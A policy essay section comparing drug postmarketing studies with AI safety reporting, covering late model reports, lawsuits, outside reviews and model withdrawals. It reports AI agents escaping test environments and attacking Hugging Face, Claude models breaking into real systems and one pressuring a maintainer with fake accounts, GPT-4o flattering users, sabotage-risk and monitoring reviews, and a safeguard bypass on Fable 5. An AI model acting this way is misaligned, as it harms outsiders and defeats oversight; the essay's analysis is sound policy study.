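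The Center for American Progress often criticizes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. The argument is convincing for those two releases. It is less clear how the government will treat a developer that refuses a request, or a model that raises concerns unrelated to cyberattacks.

Even if the framework works as a licence, it differs from drug approval. A drug sponsor knows what its trial has to show, and the public can look up many of the studies the sponsor is required to do. The AI framework is secret, and nothing the government has disclosed requires a developer to finish a study after release. The framework also leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

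California comes closer to a postmarketing requirement. Since January 2026, state law has required large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

### What a developer gains by finishing a test

In the earlier inequality, the removal threat needed to make a sponsor finish a study depends on the sponsor's risk of losing the product to a bad result and on the study's net cost as a share of profits. Both are probably small for an AI developer.

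Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is about $185 million a day. Few figures for the cost of safety testing are public, but a $50 million programme would cost less than seven hours' revenue.

Revenue overstates what Anthropic stands to lose, because the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. But a developer has already paid for a model's training by the time it releases the model, so withdrawing it would lose the revenue less the cost of running it. Suppose that loss is $2 billion over the model's life and the outstanding test costs $20 million. The cost of the test then adds one percentage point to the threat of removal needed to make the developer finish it. If there is a 10% chance of a bad result, and a 10% chance that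 a bad result forces the model off the market, the risk of losing the model this way adds another point. The developer would therefore finish the test if it saw a 2% threat of removal, whereas the sponsor of the stronger drug needed 33%.

A small reward could also replace the threat. The developer would finish the study if a good result brought it about $44 million in extra profit, or 2% of what is at stake. A reassuring report might win over some cautious business customers, but there seems to be no AI counterpart to Frank and colleagues' study of cancer drug prices, so we don't know whether a good result would earn a developer that much. Without a reward or a threat, a developer has no financial reason to run even a cheap test.

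Before release, the main cost of a test is the profit lost while waiting for it. If a new model would add $10 million a day in profit, waiting 30 days for a test costs $300 million, or 15 times the price of the test. Running the same test after release delays nothing, so a developer has a strong reason to release first and test later, and then little reason to hurry the test. Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival with a similar model can take customers while the developer waits, whereas a patent usually protects a new drug from copies.

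### A new release every few months

The FDA approves a drug for a given use once, whereas an AI developer has to replace its models often to keep up with its rivals. Each release gives outsiders another chance to ask for overdue safety work.

Suppose the government could delay the developer's next model by 30 days because a report on the last one was missing. In the example above, the delay would cost the developer $300 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of delay would have an expected cost of $30 million, more than the $20 million cost of the test. The FDA gives up most of its leverage when it approves a drug, but anyone who can delay an AI release regains that leverage within months, when the next model is due.

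The GPT-5.6 launch suggests that such leverage would work. Conner argues that OpenAI took note of what the government did to Anthropic. But there is no public sign that officials have made a release depend on an overdue safety report. Journalists, customers and campaigners can only embarrass a company that owes one. A regulator can also repeatedly fail to use its leverage, as the FDA did when it approved three more Sarepta drugs while the confirmatory trial for the company's first was unfinished.

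Frequent releases can also help a developer avoid overdue work, because it may replace a model before anyone has finished testing it.

### What outsiders can test

Independent researchers who want to test a drug need patients, doctors and often years. Anyone can pay to use a public AI model and start testing it the same day, without asking the developer to run a study.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to the institute, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made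 fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but no harm resulted.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, though with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even this imprecise result was enough to reveal a serious problem. The test also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. Ordinary customers cannot switch those safeguards off, so they might never have seen the behaviour.

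Outsiders can't test a model that the developer keeps to itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased model, Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Outsiders also can't see how the developer trained a model or what its monitoring systems recorded. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the published tests of its behaviour. Companies also seldom make safety claims that are precise enough to check. So outside tests can catch some problems that a late report would have disclosed, but they cannot replace the report.

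Some developers do open their records. METR, an independent group that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, examined the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies took part voluntarily in this pilot study, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Safety reports that came late

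The best-known late report was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new public models, and it joined similar international commitments in Seoul in 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, then published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller version on 28 April.

Google told TechCrunch that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. That happened in June, so Google met its own deadline. But the public had been using the model since March, and a promise about public releases offers little protection if a company can exempt a release by calling it experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments.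 Google replied that it was honouring them.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025, fuller version 28 April | About 3 weeks, then 34 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
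| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (sabotage report only) | 5 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 6 days |

OpenAI published its report on deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long answers, as it extended the tool from its most expensive subscription to cheaper ones. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would get no system card because the model was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety policy and published the policy in August. A safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it published no results for six weeks after the model's release.

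The 2026 case in the table is milder. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each later frontier model. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model would secretly work against its users or developer. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with an ordinary system card on 5 February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses a version of the sabotage report dated six days later. Anthropic kept its promise, but customers were already using the model.

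Anthropic also made promises in 2026 that more closely resemble a postmarketing study. AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 on 4 August. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic promised an in-depth analysis and said it would share more in the coming weeks because it wanted to be thorough. The analysis appeared 53 days later, on 23 October. That is slow given the pace of AI releases, though much faster than confirmatory trials that run years late.

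We can't calculate a completion rate from these cases. The FDA publishes a count of the studies sponsors owe, with due dates, but no US agency does the same for AI developers. Journalists and campaigners are also more likely to notice a missing report than a punctual one, so the known cases probably make lateness look more common than it is.

In several of these cases, the delay was in publishing the results. Google and xAI both said they had tested their models before release. If so, they already knew the results, and the delay kept the public from seeing them. A drug sponsor with an unfinished trial may not know the results itself. Finishing a report on completed tests costs little, so expense is a poor excuse for delay. Haste and weak penalties could explain the delays, but so could a wish to avoid bad publicity during a launch, and the dates alone are not enough to determine which explanation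 is right.

Developers can also break promises about resources. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and former staff told Fortune that the team never received that share. The plaintiff in a Hawaii lawsuit explains in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wants a court to pause OpenAI's products until, among other things, the company reinstates the commitment.

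### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models whose safeguards had been removed or turned off. Hundreds of agents reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

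Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also complained that California had singled it out for a problem that every major developer had found.

Part of California's case comes from OpenAI itself, which told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state cites that number as evidence of danger. A developer that counted these incidents less carefully would have had less to admit. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, shows the same risk. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the company concealed serious dangers from users and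 suppressed internal safety warnings. An employee's written concern may therefore become evidence in a later lawsuit.

But California also faults OpenAI for what it failed to notice. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its agents. If a court holds that a reasonable developer would have been watching, OpenAI won't be able to use its ignorance as a defence. Shavell found that companies have reason to learn about their risks when the negligence rule works this way.

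The penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 losses of control, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million users OpenAI had misled, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants a court order against the practices it considers unlawful, which could affect OpenAI more than a small fine.

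The suit differs from a drug case because OpenAI's experimental models harmed an outsider during testing, before anyone could buy them. A harsh judgment would give developers reason to contain their tests better, but also to run fewer dangerous tests. Courts could limit any drop in testing by penalising poor containment but not well-run tests.

### The research that Meta stopped

The closest software case to Merck's abandoned heart trial is a Meta study called Project Mercury. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts that are suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the filings, Meta began the study in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using its apps. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

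The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and attributed the findings to negative press coverage. They cite internal messages in which one employee defended the result as causal and another compared Meta's silence to that of tobacco companies. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, that the plaintiffs had quoted selectively, and that it had spent years making its products safer for teenagers.

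Meta's objection to the method is plausible, because participants in such a study know they have given up the app, and their expectations can affect how they say they feel. But Meta could have run a better study if it wanted the answer, and the messages suggest that some employees thought the result was sound. As with rofecoxib, the company had both scientific and commercial reasons to stop, and the filings don't establish which led it to do so.

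Other researchers had already done similar work without Meta. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks and found a small improvement in their well-being. Outsiders could do the same with users of an AI chatbot and learn how giving it up affected people on average. They would not learn which internal warnings the company had received or which users it already knew to be at risk.

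Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides and violent crimes. Many people who have never used a chatbot suffer these harms too, so, as with a drug's side effects, it is hard to tell which cases the product caused. A study linking the product to such harms could strengthen the claims of people already hurt, so its developer has more to fear from that study than from a test of hacking ability.

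### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Anthropic has published bad findings about its own models. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. On 9 September, it disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

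An outside company built all four tests. The models were supposed to work in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and notified everyone affected.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, so it did not know about the break-in when it released Opus 4.6 in February or when it wrote the model's sabotage report. A report published on time can still leave out important evidence if nobody has looked through the developer's own records.

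The discovery also suggests that outside review makes a developer search harder. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search and found it because it was preparing material for an outside party. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review turned up no further cases of similar or greater severity. Even at a dollar per review, the total would have been $9.2 million, or a little over an hour of the company's revenue.

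Anthropic may have disclosed the incidents because it thought it should, but it also had practical reasons. The victims had their own computer logs and might have traced a break-in to Anthropic, whereas nobody can trace an ordinary heart attack to a drug. Anthropic also disclosed the first three incidents in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, when news that it had hidden similar incidents would have been especially damaging. We can't tell from these disclosures whether it would be as open about a problem that only its own records could reveal.

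Publication also carries a legal risk. Anthropic traced the incidents partly to two faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It noted that it had described both in earlier system cards, which a plaintiff could cite to argue that the incidents were foreseeable. Anthropic published its account anyway, so fear of liability does not always prevent publication.

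Bad findings can cost a developer money even if its product stays on the market. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents. The r in the inequality should include such losses, as it did for a drug whose sales fell after a failed trial.

### METR's reviews

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before the 2026 incidents came to light. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two models that Anthropic had rated as posing a very low but not negligible risk. The review appeared on 28 October 2025, more than five months after Anthropic released the first of them, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had written the pilot report as practice for possible future obligations, so neither the report nor the review was overdue.

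Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published a review of the section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's or users' intentions, on 20 October, 97 days after that date. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

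The reviewers had seen Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some of those examples may have been too sensitive to publish, for instance because they would help someone evade the monitoring. Even so, a report can be finished and published and still leave its readers with too favourable a view.

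Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The fact that such a critical review was published is good evidence that Anthropic did not suppress this one. A veto is still a poor arrangement, because readers cannot learn about a review that a developer has blocked.

The terms were better for the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

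Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and the August report lists an update to it among the changes since the previous report. An update can be justified, since nobody has much experience measuring this risk. But it means an AI developer can revise the standard by which others judge its models, whereas a drug sponsor cannot decide alone what its confirmatory trial must show.

An outside review can also improve a report after release. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This resembles the FDA asking for a better analysis, except that Anthropic took part voluntarily and METR could not order a change.

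### Which incentives carry over

Much like a drug sponsor, an AI developer can earn large sums from a product while safety work remains unfinished, and outside California and the European Union it may owe nobody a report. But the developer has less financial reason to avoid the work. Confirmatory drug trials are expensive and often decide whether a product survives, while most AI evaluations cost little and rarely threaten a model's place on the market. These evaluations are more like the drug safety studies discussed earlier, which sponsors seem to neglect mainly because they face little penalty. A modest penalty might therefore be enough to get AI reports published on time. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is only about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, but publishing a report on tests the developer has already finished may cost less than that.

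Governments may have more leverage after release with AI, because the developer soon wants to release another model. So far the US government has shown that it can delay a launch over security fears. It has not publicly used that power to obtain unfinished safety work, and under a secret framework outsiders could not tell whether it was trying to.

The evidence that developers fear bad findings is weaker. Meta's messages resemble Merck's slide, but they concern social media, and no comparable document has emerged showing that an AI developer postponed an evaluation because it feared the result. Fear probably matters most for slow or diffuse harms to users, where past victims could sue and only a large study could prove the link. It should matter less for computer break-ins, which leave records on other people's computers. Figueroa and colleagues warn that companies may prefer not to investigate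 a product the regulator already tolerates, and this warning applies best to slow or diffuse harms.

Researchers could use publication dates to test whether fear of bad findings delays safety reports, as Tibau's team did with cancer drugs. They would record how long after release each developer published its report, then check whether reports with worse findings took longer. The number of releases is growing fast enough to make this possible within a few years. But the comparison would miss models whose reports never appeared, and a developer that published promptly but left out its worst examples would look better than it should.

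## Finding test subjects for, and withdrawing, an AI model already in use

Confirmatory drug trials lose recruits after approval because patients can get the drug without joining. Most AI evaluations need no recruits, and testers can repeat them after release as long as the developer keeps the model running.

Studies of how AI affects people need volunteers. Such studies might test whether AI speeds up people's work, helps a beginner do something dangerous or makes a lonely person lonelier. A controlled trial of these effects needs a group that goes without AI, and some people now refuse to do that even when paid.

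### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) described how such refusals spoiled its experiment on programmers. The group measures how much AI speeds up programming because faster programming may speed up AI research. Its first study, from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete a task when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

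METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on their own projects and described each task before starting it. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for that task, and the programmers recorded how long it took, for more than 800 tasks in total. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

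METR considers these estimates unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

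Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time by 10% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, saving 25% overall. If she keeps 15 of those 30 out of the study, the measured saving falls to about 19%. If she keeps out all 30, it falls to 10%. The estimate also falls if the programmers AI helps most refuse to join. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. In the heart-implant trials, the patients with the most to gain were also the most likely to stay out.

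METR could not just ask the programmers how much AI sped them up, because its first study had shown that people judge this badly. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more. If the 800 tasks took three hours each on average, the old rate would have cost about $240,000 more, a trivial sum for a large AI developer.

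The group is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody could withhold any. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also solve part of the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

Weak incentives can't explain METR's trouble finding test subjects, since METR wanted the answer and gained nothing from delay. The FDA's remedy of fully enrolling a trial before approval wouldn't help much either, because programmers waiting for a new model already have last year's model and its competitors, and the control group has to give up all of them.

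### Keeping a control group away from AI

Researchers can still keep people from using AI if they control the place and the equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants, mostly undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

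Everyone worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. For the control group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, on the devices and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home.

Only four of the 76 people in the control group later reported using AI to help with the study, none of them in more than a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had gotten the full benefit of AI, the measured difference would have shrunk by only about 5%. The count relies on people admitting they broke the rules, but it is far below the crossover in the drug and device trials. The study paid people by the hour with a bonus for finishing, and it excluded anyone who refused random assignment. Participants had to give up AI only for the study's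 tasks, whereas METR asked programmers to give it up in their real work.

The trial's main weakness was that only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Given these results, a very large benefit from those models is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

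The models available to the AI group also changed during the study, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, five days after OpenAI removed o4-mini, one of the models tested, from ChatGPT. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst risk from the most advanced models. Eight months to publication is quick for a drug trial, and the drug does not change in that time.

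Blinding is even harder. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that no placebo exists for chatbot access. Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the version of the model and checking whether participants follow the rules. If participants might share the AI's answers, as in a school class, researchers may need to assign the whole class to the same group. The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for claims of new effects. At 80% power, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants, which would be a serious burden for a study that already struggles to find people.

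Recruiting would be hardest for trials that test whether months of conversation with a chatbot worsen users' delusions or loneliness. The people most attached to the chatbot are the least likely to accept months without it, and a trial without them could miss the harm.

Unlike drug sponsors, AI developers can partly avoid this problem by giving different versions of a model to randomly chosen users and comparing the results, so nobody has to give up AI. The comparison can show whether a change made the chatbot worse, if the developer measures the right thing, but not whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

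### The update that flattered users

OpenAI measured the wrong thing in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model already in use in ChatGPT, with an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company believes that the added signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

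Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

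No drug company could replace every patient's tablets with an older version in a day. Reversing the update also cost OpenAI little, because customers kept using ChatGPT. For an update, the profit at stake (V in the earlier inequality) is only the extra profit the new version brings over the old one. A regulator would therefore meet less resistance to reversing an update than to removing a drug, but the threat of reversal would also give a developer less reason to finish a test.

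### Retiring GPT-4o

Users objected far more when OpenAI removed GPT-4o altogether. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI did so when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored GPT-4o within 24 hours after paying customers complained. Some customers said they needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. For every 100 million daily users, that is still 100,000 people, about the number of patients who were taking midodrine when the FDA backed down. Users protested again, and some built their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This time OpenAI went ahead, but it kept the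 model available to outside software through its programming interface (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

Two studies of posts from the #Keep4o protest give some idea of what users feared losing. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts. About 27% expressed personal attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work, with some posts doing both. One user called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined about 57,400 posts and found that 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, while another 10% concerned users' rights and how companies should govern AI. People who post under a protest slogan aren't typical users, so these shares don't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's customers.

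Users' attachment to a model may itself be a reason for concern. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Users might defend a chatbot because of the same flattery that makes it harmful, whereas patients defend a drug because they believe it treats their disease. The people who tried the April update before its launch had liked it.

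OpenAI retired GPT-4o to concentrate on newer models, but a protest by users delayed the retirement by about six months. A regulator without a commercial reason to persist might have given up. OpenAI did not cite a safety finding, so the protest shows how strongly some users felt the loss, but not whether they would have accepted it if they had known of a danger.

### The June 2026 export order

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's staff and those living in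 the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models but kept its other models available.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

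Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

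The department did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

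Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work. In the company's own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check at least part of its claim. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from anyone.

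Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called the order's breadth unprecedented and found no explanation of why the department had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected hostility because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. In Europe, some lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch".

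The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The FDA, by contrast, must offer a drug's sponsor a hearing before withdrawing an approval.

On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners, including US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in the commerce secretary's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change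 or the company fails to keep its commitments.

As part of the model's return, Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which inconveniences users. The published terms set no deadline for Anthropic to finish any particular study.

| Removal | Who decided | From decision to loss of access | What users could turn to |
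|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin for breast cancer, 2010–11 | FDA | 11 months | Off-label prescriptions |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | About a day | The previous version |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days' notice | Newer OpenAI models |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Same day | Older Anthropic models |

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has the public procedure that the United States lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include those behind chatbots. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes increasingly severe powers. The Commission can demand documents, then test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary, and finally require changes.

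*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer. If the developer of a model that poses a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Such a promise could be similar to a postmarketing requirement, particularly if it included further tests and a deadline.

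The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion, hundreds of times the $10 million limit for an overdue drug safety study. Developers of the most advanced models also have a legal duty to assess systemic risks, so the Commission can penalise a missing assessment without proving that the model is dangerous. A developer with a reassuring but incomplete record therefore has reason to take the penalty seriously.

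The Commission has used little of this power. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it was still assessing their replies on 6 December 2026, but formal investigations could open that month or in January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. The Commission has not publicly asked any developer to withdraw a model.

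The European Commission may prefer not to withdraw a model. In its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials describe technical talks with developers as their "first tool of choice" and formal powers as an option if talks fail. Christoph adds that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers over them but imposed no fines in the first year. Four months without a withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is timid.

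### The cost of removing a model

Withdrawing an AI model usually does less immediate harm than withdrawing a drug. Most users can switch to an older version or a competitor the same day, whereas midodrine's patients, according to one doctor, had no alternative. Developers can also often repair a fault without withdrawing the model, which is impossible with tablets that patients have already taken home. OpenAI did this by changing GPT-4o's instructions, and Anthropic did it by adding a filter.

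Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more people build on it. A company that has spent months adjusting its software to one model may find that another responds differently, and a hospital or government office may be unable to switch immediately. American officials seem to have understood this, since organisations protecting critical infrastructure were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. The government would find it harder to withdraw a model that had been in use for a year.

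AI models also have short lives, which reduces the benefit of withdrawing one. Suppose a faulty model does $2 million of net harm a day, its developer will replace it in 60 days, and withdrawing it would cost users $50 million in disruption. Withdrawing it immediately would prevent $120 million of harm, which outweighs the disruption. If the safety study that reveals the fault takes 40 days, withdrawal would prevent only $40 million of harm, and a regulator weighing the costs would leave the model in use. A drug sponsor may need years of delay to avoid withdrawal this way, while an AI developer might need six weeks. The study would still be useful if the next model had the same fault.

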